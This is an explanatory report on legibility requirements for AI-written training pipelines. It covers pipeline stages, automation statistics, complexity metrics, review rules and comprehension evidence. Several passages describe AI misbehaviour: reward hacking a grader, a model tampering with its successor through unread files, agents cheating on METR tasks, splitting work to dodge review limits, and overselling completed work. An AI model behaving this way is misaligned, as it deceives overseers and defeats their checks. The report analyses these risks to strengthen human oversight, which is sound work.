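# Requiring AI-built training pipelines to be readable by humans, and what it costs in capability

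## What is an AI-built training pipeline, and how much of one does AI write today?

A training pipeline is everything that turns data and computing power into a trained AI model: the training code, the rules for choosing and mixing data, the settings, the programs that grade the model's answers, and the scripts that run it all. People at AI companies used to write nearly all of it. AI systems now write much of it, and the resulting models help write the next pipeline.

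The AI system that writes a pipeline is the predecessor, and the model the pipeline produces is the successor. The two can be versions of the same model. When OpenAI announced its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it credited Codex with helping to monitor and debug the training run for that release (the announcement is quoted at length in Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). Early versions of the model helped OpenAI's staff improve the training of later ones.

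One proposal for keeping people in charge of this process is a legibility requirement, under which a company may use AI-written pipeline work only if the work meets a stated standard of legibility. Legibility here means how well a qualified person can work out, in the time available, what a piece of code or a data recipe does and why. A data recipe is the set of rules that decide which data a model trains on, in what proportions and order, and how to filter or generate them. People would review the work before anyone trains a successor with it. Some parts of a pipeline are much easier to read than others, so this section goes through them in order, using a language model as the example.

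### The parts of a pipeline

Engineers collect training text from web crawls, books, code repositories and licensed archives, then filter out much of it. Some filters are plain rules, such as "drop any page with fewer than fifty words", which an AI system can write in seconds and a person can read about as fast. Other filters are small neural networks that score each page for quality. A person can read the code that calls such a network and see the cut-off score, but the network itself is a large table of learned numbers, with no written logic to follow.

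AI systems also write some of the data. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), synthetic data is becoming more important to AI development. Nobody can read a billion synthetic documents, so a reviewer can realistically check only a sample and the program or prompt that produced them.

**Mixture weights.** The next choice is how much of each kind of data the model trains on. Each source gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the program that feeds the model draws from each source in proportion to its weight. Suppose the run covers 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and computer code has a weight of 0.15. The model then trains on 1.5 trillion tokens of code. If the collection has only 0.5 trillion tokens of code, the model goes over them three times. At a weight of 0.20, it goes over them four times.

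A list of mixture weights fits on one screen and is in one sense the most readable part of the pipeline, but the reason for a particular weight can be much harder to recover. If an AI system ran several hundred small experiments and kept the mixture that scored best, a reader can see that a weight is 0.15 but may find no better explanation for it than that score.

**Pretraining code.** Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. At each step the code takes a batch of text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. It computes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then it finds the gradient g, the direction in which a small change in the model's parameters θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the other way:

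θ_new = θ_old − η · g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Real systems use more elaborate update rules, but the core of the loop still fits on a page or two. Most of the code supports the loop by splitting the model across thousands of chips, saving its state, recovering from hardware failures and making training faster.

AI systems have become very good at speeding up training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs each time it releases a model. It gives Claude, its AI system, code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting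 code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. As Anthropic describes it, the test rewards speed and checks correctness but does not score whether a person could follow the resulting code.

**Post-training tasks and graders.** A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks. Post-training fixes this, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the grader might run ten tests and return the fraction that pass.

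Mistakes in the pipeline carry over directly into the successor model. If a grader only checks the output for the word "passed", a model can get full marks by printing that word. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training will strengthen the habit. A person who reads the grader can notice the flaw, but a predecessor model can write thousands of graders. Some graders are themselves language models that follow a written rubric. People can read the rubric, but the process that turns it into a particular score happens inside a neural network.

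**Configuration.** A configuration file lists the settings for a training run, such as the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, and which data and graders to load. These files are short, but one wrong line can do a lot of damage. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and by testing one setting at a time, it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, when the company would normally expect two or three days. Some wrong settings are harder to notice than a crash. For example, a learning rate ten times too small gives a model that runs fine but is worse than it should have been.

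**Evaluation.** The last stage tests the model with benchmarks of ability, checks for dangerous behaviour and comparisons with earlier models. AI systems can write the questions, run them and summarise the results, and people can read all three. One worry is that the evaluations won't be independent of the graders. If the same predecessor wrote both, they may share a misunderstanding, and the successor will score well on both despite it.

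A real pipeline is less orderly than this. The research institute Epoch AI decided against sorting AI development tasks by stage, partly because some, like writing experiment code, recur at every stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that training is far more complicated than pretraining followed by post-training. People also intervene during a run, often by rule of thumb, so some of what shapes a model may never appear in the code.

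The finished model is an enormous array of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from its code how it will behave. For this reason, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, would not require explanations of a model's inner workings, but they would require staff to understand the design, the implementation and the process. A legibility requirement likewise covers how people and AI systems made the model, while the trained network stays opaque.

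### How a change gets in

To change shared code, an engineer, or now an AI agent, usually makes a copy, edits it, and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a short description. Automatic tests run, and then a reviewer reads the old lines beside the new ones and approves, questions or rejects the proposal. This reading is called code review. After approval, the team merges the change into the shared codebase, and the next training run uses it.

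Pull requests are convenient to read, but reading them one at a time is sometimes a poor way to understand a change. Bodkin and colleagues define a "contribution" by its purpose, such as a new training recipe or an added dataset, and point out that one contribution may take many pull requests and hundreds of separate agent runs. A reviewer could find every piece reasonable and never see how the pieces together affect the model.

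An AI may also review the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. After studying past incidents on claude.ai, the company estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That estimate concerns bugs in a product and does not cover mistakes such as a bad mixture weight.

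There is little evidence on whether people could read the code if they tried. Anthropic counts code as good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Its staff do not fully agree on how well Claude's code meets the second criterion, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. These are the opinions of people who use Claude and work for Anthropic.

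### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In June 2026, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Its leaders had also cited 90% or more, a figure that included scripts and experimental code. Estimates can vary widely with the definition used, even within one company. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson put the company-wide share between 70% and 90%.

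Such claims have been premature before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. About seven months later, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside researcher doubted that this was true even of Anthropic. It is probably true of Anthropic now. In a stock-market filing, the company reported that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It also reported that its average engineer contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. A quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold for the typical engineer and said that even this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

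Lines of code are a crude measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced another, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale for rating tasks in AI research and development. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it works autonomously. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

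Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale quite subjective. For legibility, a bigger problem is that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. So the 26% could describe researchers who know exactly what Claude built, or researchers who approved it after looking only at the final score.

Anthropic does monitor its agents' actions closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it runs. According to Raj, further automated checks flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person sees about 50 of them. This kind of monitoring is better at catching forbidden actions than poor choices. A data filter that quietly discards the wrong pages breaks no rule, so it would presumably be allowed to run.

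On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI uses a different measure, agent working time. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. People still had to steer the agents a good deal, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. In January most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. Their use for technical help and for monitoring runs has since grown, while high-level planning remains a tiny fraction of their output.

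The public figures for Google are less detailed. Chan and colleagues cite its parent company, Alphabet, as saying that AI generates 50% of new code there. Later in 2026, Bodkin and colleagues cited chief executive Sundar Pichai and placed Google among companies where AI writes 75% or more.

None of these numbers isolates the training pipeline. A button fix on claude.ai counts toward Anthropic's share just as a rewritten data filter does, and hours of agent time are weak evidence of whose decisions shaped the model. The Anthropic filing comes closest to direct evidence. It lists Claude's tasks as running experiments, generating and processing training data, automating evaluations, and writing and reviewing code. These cover most of the steps above, but the filing gives no percentages. A fair guess is that AI now writes most of the lines in a pipeline at Anthropic, and perhaps at OpenAI, while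 people still make most of the large choices about what to build.

The companies also report on themselves, and outside checks have only begun. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published one in November 2026 after Anthropic gave it unusually deep access. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

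### Must people be able to read it?

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, agreed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless if people don't understand what they are approving. They also argue for reading the pipeline early, because a flaw that passes from it into a trained model may be impossible to detect afterwards, and removing it means training again.

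Reading code takes time, and Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. Some researchers at the leading companies say they hardly look at raw code any more. The Hyperdimensional essay notes that no rule requires AI-engineered AI systems to be explainable. It opposes writing one for now, citing doubt that officials could design it well.

Requiring that people be able to read this work could mean weaker models for the same computing power, higher spending, or slower development, which together make up the requirement's capability cost. No published study has measured that cost on a frontier training run. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which models write code under constraints, training components found by automated search, and records of how people review code.

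## What would a legibility requirement ask for?

A legibility requirement would ask that AI-written pipeline work be modular, documented and conventionally structured. Those terms are too vague to enforce, since two engineers can disagree about whether a script is modular, and a company in a hurry could call almost anything documented. An enforceable version needs conditions that a person or a program can check.

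An early, related proposal went much further. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) suggested that language models write the next AI system itself as ordinary program code, with a reviewed pull request for each new feature. Reviewers could then spot a dangerous goal by reading the code, delete an unwanted rule without retraining, and trace any behaviour to the change that introduced it. Segerie and Gédéon called this speculative but found some encouragement in chess. The program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020, gained more than 700 rating points over ten versions while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

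Their own prototype was less encouraging. It recognised one class of flower photographs by combining tiny networks that each detected a part, such as a petal or a stem. Its accuracy was 76% on a test where guessing gives 50%, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the ordinary way. People also had to sort the image fragments by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

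A legibility requirement asks for far less, since it leaves the successor itself opaque. The 16-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how much the requirement would reduce capability. Under both proposals, people inspect AI-written work in pull requests.

### Turning the words into conditions

Training code and data recipes need different conditions, because they are hard to read for different reasons. One workable set is:

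| | Training code | Data recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Each function does one job, and engineers can test or replace it without editing the rest | Each source, filter and weight is a separate entry, and people can switch one off without rewriting the others |
| Documented | The change comes with its purpose, the experiments behind it and any known side effects | Each entry has an origin, a reason and evidence, plus samples of what a filter removes and the prompt behind any synthetic data |
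| Conventional | The code uses the team's standard libraries, names and layout, and its author marks every departure | Every recipe uses the same format and the same unit, such as share of tokens |

Modularity is the easiest of these to test, because a reviewer can try replacing a part. Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal network in their flower detector with another that they had trained separately on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. An engineer could test a training script the same way, by swapping its learning-rate schedule for a plain one and checking that everything else still runs.

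Convention helps because a reviewer who has read many training loops with the same layout will notice an odd line. But new training methods are unconventional, and a strict rule requiring convention would ban them. The condition in the table only requires the author to mark departures from convention, so that reviewers know where to look closely.

### Counting complexity

A program can enforce some standards without human judgement by scanning every change and rejecting those above a limit. The usual starting point is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. It equals one plus the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, so a function whose only decision points are three "if" statements scores 4.

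Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, used this count to build two measures for a test in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own code (both measures usually got worse as the agents went on). The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function f gets a mass, where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of source lines:

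mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

The square root keeps length from dominating, so a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion then compares the heavy functions with the whole:

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

The cut-off of 10 comes from Radon, a popular tool for analysing Python code.

Suppose a data-loading file has three functions. The first has a complexity of 16 and runs to 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. The other two each run to 25 lines and have a complexity of 4, so each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Only the first function is above the cut-off, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80.

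The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern, are copies of other code, or both) ÷ (all lines of code)

The example file has 150 lines. If 24 match a wasteful pattern, 30 are copies, and 9 fall in both groups, then 45 lines count and verbosity is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30.

Orlanski and colleagues measured bloat and tangling separately because either can increase with little change in the other, and a single maintainability score would not distinguish them. Their list of 137 wasteful patterns draws partly on common social media complaints, so some of it is a matter of taste.

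Limits like these are easy to satisfy without making the code clearer. An AI system could cut the 100-line function into three pieces with five decisions each. Each piece would have a complexity of 6, and erosion would fall from 0.80 to zero. The split helps a reviewer if the pieces are "read", "filter" and "mix", but if they are "part 1", "part 2" and "part 3", the reviewer has to jump between three places to follow the same tangled logic.

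For data recipes the measures are close to useless. A file with forty unexplained weights contains no decisions at all.

### Rules for the change and its owner

Another kind of standard covers how a change gets into the code. The nearest existing example comes from PyTorch, an open-source library that researchers use to build and train neural networks, so its code already runs inside many training pipelines. In May 2026, after a meeting of its compiler team, PyTorch (2026) published a playbook for AI-written code that is part description of current habits and part proposal.

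PyTorch requires a human to read every line of an ordinary change and take responsibility for it. It sets no maximum size, but whoever submits a big change must write down the order in which to read it and keep cosmetic edits separate from edits that alter what the code does. A person should answer reviewers' questions. This is partly courtesy, but it also makes it harder for people to submit code they do not understand.

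PyTorch also plans to strengthen ownership. Each area of the code would have an owner who knows how all of it works, and changes to that area would wait for the owner's endorsement. After a set time, a change could go ahead without it under normal review, so that an absent owner doesn't block everyone.

A legibility requirement could also limit the size of each pull request, say to 400 changed lines. An agent could get around this limit by splitting one large contribution into forty small ones, so the stated purpose would have to cover the whole contribution, and each pull request would have to refer to that purpose.

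Process rules leave records, so an auditor can easily check that people followed them. Following the rules is weaker evidence of understanding, since a named owner can approve a small, well-labelled change after a glance.

A company can also give the rule to the AI system that writes the code. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, did this in March 2026 with autoresearch, a system in which one agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits a single file of about 630 lines, which holds the model, the update rule and the training loop. It may not change the file that prepares the data. In a third file, Karpathy tells the agent in plain English to prefer simplicity. He writes that a small gain is not worth ugly complexity, and that removing code without losing performance is a great outcome.

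Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. When Karpathy applied those changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model, it trained 11% faster. Kahn mentions no comparison run without the preference for simplicity, so we can't tell from the 11% whether the preference limited the improvement. Karpathy also acknowledged that frontier training code is orders of magnitude longer than 630 lines.

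The changes were easy to read, but a reader could see what one did and still not know why it worked. Garry's List reproduces Karpathy's notes from a run of 83 experiments, in which the agent kept 15 changes. One halves the batch size, another raises a learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8, and another lengthens the cool-down at the end of training. The reason given for the longer cool-down is "more cooldown helps", which only restates the result.

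Changes found by search also need a record of how many were tried. If all 700 changes had been useless and each had a 1% chance of looking helpful by luck, about seven would still have looked helpful. A reviewer who receives only the changes that looked helpful cannot allow for the effect of luck.

### Testing the reader

Legibility depends on what a qualified person can work out in the time available, so the most direct standard is a timed test in which qualified people try to understand the pipeline.

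In one version of the test, reviewers read a change without running it and predict what it does. For example, they might predict what happens to a web page with forty words, what score a particular grader gives to an empty answer, or which source supplies the most tokens after step 600,000. Running the code then shows whether they were right.

In another version, someone plants a fault, such as a reversed comparison that makes a filter keep the worst pages, and reviewers get perhaps 45 minutes to find it. Some reviewers must receive a clean copy, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

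These tests are hard to pass by renaming functions, but they are slow and noisy. Ten reviewers spending 45 minutes each put seven and a half hours of skilled work into a single change. If seven of the ten find the fault, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. People who know they are in a test probably also read more carefully than usual.

A company could not test every change this way, but it could test a sample and use the results to set the limits that are easier to check. If reviewers keep failing on code that passes the complexity limit, the limit is too loose or measures the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues propose a related check, the comprehension audit, which tests whether a company's staff understand their own AI-written work.

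### One data mixture, written two ways

The following invented example is a mixture for a pretraining run, as an AI system might write it after a long automated search:

```python
S = [("a3", .41), ("a7", .22), ("c1", .15), ("q2", .14), ("z9", .08)]

def w(t):
    r = {k: v * (1 + .3 * (k[0] == "c") * (t > 6e5)) for k, v in S}
    n = sum(r.values())
    return {k: v / n for k, v in r.items()}
```

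The function takes the step number t and returns the weight of each source. After step 600,000, the expression `(t > 6e5)` changes from 0 to 1, so the script multiplies c1's weight by 1.3 and rescales all five weights to add up to 1. This raises c1's share from 15% to 0.195 ÷ 1.045, or about 18.7%.

Here is the same mixture as a documented recipe:

```yaml
owner: Ana Ruiz
unit: share of training tokens
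steps_1_to_600000:
  web_pages: 0.41
  books: 0.22
  code: 0.15
  reference_works: 0.14
  synthetic_maths: 0.08
after_step_600000:
  web_pages: 0.39
  books: 0.21
  code: 0.19
  reference_works: 0.13
  synthetic_maths: 0.08
reason_for_change: >
  Extra code late in training raised the coding score in 3 of 3
  small runs (412, 413, 415). We tried 60 other schedules.
synthetic_maths_origin: >
  Written by the predecessor. Prompt and 200 samples attached.
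```

A reviewer can get quite different answers from the two files:

| Question | From the script | From the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the early training is code? | 15%, if the reviewer can find out that c1 means code and that the weights count tokens | 15% of tokens |
| Does the mixture change during the run? | Yes, after some algebra | Yes, after step 600,000 |
| Why does it change? | No answer | Better coding scores in three small runs, out of 61 schedules tried |
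| Does the successor train on the predecessor's own writing? | No answer | Yes, for 8% of tokens |
| Did the small runs really show a gain? | No answer | Only if the reviewer looks up the three runs |
| Is the synthetic maths correct? | No answer | Only for the samples that the reviewer checks |

The script passes the code metrics easily. Its one function has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, since Radon counts each of the two loop-like expressions as a decision. Erosion is therefore zero. The switch at step 600,000 doesn't add to the count because the script writes it as a multiplication. An AI system working under a strict complexity limit could easily start using tricks like this.

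The recipe is only useful if the training program loads that same file. If people keep it as a separate description, it will stop matching the program the first time someone edits only one of them.

The readable version is also less precise. It rounds weights to two decimal places, so code ends up at 19% instead of 18.7%. That is very unlikely to hurt the model. But suppose the search had found that the best mixture shifts a little at every step in response to the model's current errors. A short list of phases couldn't describe that, and the company would have to choose between a simpler mixture and a recipe that people can't really read.

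### How much of the pipeline to cover

The broadest version of the requirement covers every line of code, including the code that splits a model across chips or restarts a crashed job. A narrower version covers only the parts that shape how the successor behaves, which are the data filters and data weights, the prompts for synthetic data, the graders, the training settings, and the evaluations that decide which version to keep. The argument for the narrower version is that review capacity, the amount of work qualified people can read and understand in a given time, is limited, so time spent on restart scripts leaves less for graders.

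PyTorch already makes a distinction of this sort. The project does not accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main codebase, but team members experiment with it in separate repositories under certain conditions. A person must own the code and review its overall design. People also design its interface with the rest of the system, and it should be possible to throw the code out and rewrite it. Ideally, other software can verify the output, so that bugs do little damage. The project is willing to consider unreviewed code for the main codebase if it comes with a reviewed verifier, though as of May 2026 it had never done this.

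The line is harder to draw in a training pipeline, because code written only for speed can accidentally change the model. A fast data loader that silently skips very long documents changes the training mixture, just as editing the mixture weights would. If a model were ever to tamper with its successor, the files nobody reads would also be the obvious place to do it.

A safer rule would cover every part by default. A part would be exempt only once people had designed its interface and an automatic test was comparing its output with that of a reference implementation, a simple and readable version of the same program. Such a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, so the exemption carries some risk. For learned components, such as the neural networks that filter web pages, the rule can cover only the code and data that produced them.

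It also matters when the requirement applies, because most experimental code never reaches a real training run. If it had applied when a change entered the pipeline, people would have had to read only 20 of the 700 autoresearch experiments, or fewer than 3%, plus a log of the rest. Applying it to every experiment would take far more work and add very little protection for the successor.

### What companies and laws already require

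Even the closest published policies do not require a readable pipeline. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration.

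Some of the guidelines overlap with a legibility requirement. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers clean training datasets with AI agents and with manual review. They cover only the reinforcement learning stage, so they would not apply to a pretraining mixture like the one above.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as data it generated or answers it graded. This tracing requirement is close to the origin entry in a data recipe. None of the guidelines in these accounts concerns whether people can follow the training code.

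According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. For models still in training, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which cut a model off from outside systems. These limit the damage a model can do during training without requiring anyone to understand the training recipe.

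Anthropic tried something closer to a review of data recipes. It checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its Constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company no longer runs this check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews were missing. That may mean the existing reviews are good. But the check looked only for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect, so its result is weaker evidence about subtle problems, or about whether any person understood the data.

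Existing law comes closest to a legibility requirement in its documentation rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation of the model and its training and to provide it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the main design choices, the reasons for them, and how the provider obtained and filtered the data. A company could meet this requirement by accurately describing a pipeline whose code none of its staff can follow.

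Company rules written with these laws in mind also tend to apply late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU Act and California's frontier AI law, applies its risk processes to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. A legibility requirement would have to take effect before training starts.

Documentation can also be nearly empty. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI's public description listed "diverse datasets" that included public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. A reviewer could not use that description to answer any of the questions in the table about the invented mixture, though regulators could ask for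 more.

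## Does readable code help people find what is wrong with it?

A legibility requirement makes a pipeline safer only if people who read the code catch faults they would otherwise miss. The code the predecessor writes may do something slightly different from what people wanted. A reviewer who knows the intended behavior and can follow the code can compare the two before anyone trains a successor.

Suppose a company wants to discard very short web pages, and the predecessor writes this filter:

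```python
def keep(page):
    """Drop pages with fewer than 50 words."""
    return len(page.text) >= 50
```

In Python, `len` counts the characters in a piece of text, so the filter keeps any page of 50 characters or more, which is about nine words. The code runs without an error and would pass the most obvious tests, because it rejects an empty page and keeps a long article. A reviewer who compares the description with the last line can spot the mistake in seconds. Without the description, the reviewer would have no reason to think the 50-character cut-off was unintended.

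Modularity also helps here, because the whole decision is in one function. If the length check were spread over three files, the reviewer would have to make sure that no other code counted the words properly.

Reviewers cannot find every problem by reading code, however clear it is. Some behaviour emerges only in training, and a recipe that people fully understand can still have unintended effects.

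Reviews of scientific papers give some idea of what reading code can expose. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had compared a paper's code with its claims. One confirmed from the code that a paper had a data leak, which usually means that test data has slipped into the training data and inflated the results. Another wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. These are individual comments, and one expert had not read all the code and so could not be certain. AI systems also did the initial reading, so the comments show that the faults could be found in the code, but not that people would have found them.

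### What experiments on reading code have measured

Working out what a change does is a large part of a reviewer's job. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that identified understanding as a central challenge in code review. It also cites a study in which most of the changes that resulted from reviews improved structure or documentation, and only a minority fixed logic or larger defects. Clearer code might leave reviewers more time for the logic, though that is a guess.

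*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional developers working in C# each looked for a defect in a short piece of code whose names were whole words, abbreviations or single letters. They found the defect fastest with whole words. The researchers timed successful searches, so the result is weak evidence about defects that people never found. In the invented data mixture from the previous section, `c1` would probably slow a reader down even more than an ordinary abbreviation, because its meaning isn't in the file.

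Some of the evidence on code structure comes from eye tracking, which records where people look and for how long. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment that tested a rule against deep nesting, which means putting loops and conditions inside other loops and conditions. Readers' eyes rested for less time on code that followed the rule. Whether the code was logically correct made no difference to total review time, so readers apparently did not slow down when the code was wrong.

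Another experiment found that people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more faults. This counts slightly against the requirement, since clearer code seems to shorten the time people spend looking. But reviewers naturally look longer at something odd once they notice it, so the extra time may be a result of finding the fault.

Khojah and colleagues ran an experiment on how people review code they believe an AI wrote. They gave 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations four Python files each, averaging 77 lines. Participants had up to ten minutes to review each file. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool and added the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, which separates the effect of the label from that of the code.

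Participants looked longer at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. They did not scan them more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompts, some as background and others as a requirement to check the code against. One function in the files converts Celsius to Kelvin, but its description mentions Fahrenheit. A reviewer who saw only the code and the description would know that one was wrong but not which. The attached prompt specifies Kelvin, so the description is wrong. A legibility requirement could get the same benefit with little effort by making agents attach the original human instruction to each change.

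Measures such as looking time are indirect, and some newer experiments test understanding with questions. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants answer four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code, including one that requires them to work out in their heads what the code does when it runs. A limit of two to three minutes for the questions discourages them from putting off reading the code until the quiz.

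*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who knew it was about comprehension might study the code unusually closely. A company that runs timed tests on its own reviewers couldn't easily hide the purpose this way.

### Would tests and results be enough?

The main objection to requiring all this reading is that code can be shown to work without anyone reading it. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who said AI wrote all of his code, has published a sequence of steps towards fuller automation. At the third step, people ask what information the model was missing rather than whether anyone read the code. Cherny puts Anthropic at the third step and himself at the fourth. He relies on automated review and sandboxes throughout, and warns others to establish trust in these loops before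 automating further.

He is probably right about some parts of a pipeline. If a predecessor rewrites a data loader to run faster, engineers can feed the same pages to both versions and check that the batches are identical. Reading the new loader would add little. Running code also finds faults that readers easily miss. A person reading the configuration file could have missed the debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs.

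The loader is an easy case because the correct behaviour is whatever the old version did. A new data filter or grader usually has only a specification, and deciding whether code meets a specification takes judgement. For example, the instruction "remove duplicate pages" leaves open whether two copies of a news story with different dates are duplicates, which copy to keep, and whether to remove duplicates before or after the quality filter. An agent will often decide these points without mentioning it. Tests written by the same agent will rely on the same interpretation, just as graders and evaluations built by one predecessor can share a mistake.

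A programming contest avoids this problem because a fixed set of tests determines what counts as correct, but most pipeline work has no such tests. AI reviewers can help, but they also make systematic errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes biases that appear when language models judge whether code meets a requirement without running any tests, and the prompt also asks for explanations and fixes.

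People check results unevenly, which weakens the argument that a team can fix mistakes as they show up in results. Researchers look for bugs when an experiment disappoints but usually move on when it succeeds.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a data recipe, and 10 of them help. Bugs in the experiments hide five of the good changes and make five useless ones look good. The researchers recheck the surprising failures and recover four of the hidden changes, but nobody rechecks the successes. The team adopts 14 changes, and five of them, more than a third, do nothing.

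Repeating the experiments would expose some of the five, and a useless change in a data recipe may do little harm anyway. But repetition won't expose an error that occurs every time. If a broken filter lets benchmark questions into the training data, the benchmark score will rise in every run, so the gain will look real. Finding the error by reading the filter takes much less work. If an evaluation makes a model look safer than it is, the error might not be discovered until after release.

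METR has found successes of this kind in its own measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, human reviewers found that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that the automatic score counted as successes.

### When the agent writes its own explanation

The documentation exposed the faulty word filter because, luckily, it matched what the company wanted and only the code was wrong. An agent that misunderstands an instruction will often write the misunderstanding into both the code and the documentation, so the two will agree. Documentation by the agent that wrote the code helps people find their way around it, but it is weak evidence that the code is right.

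Agents also sometimes claim to have done more than they have. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, looked for this in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from their own work. They defined overselling as messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every case Opus had marked as severe, meaning that it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

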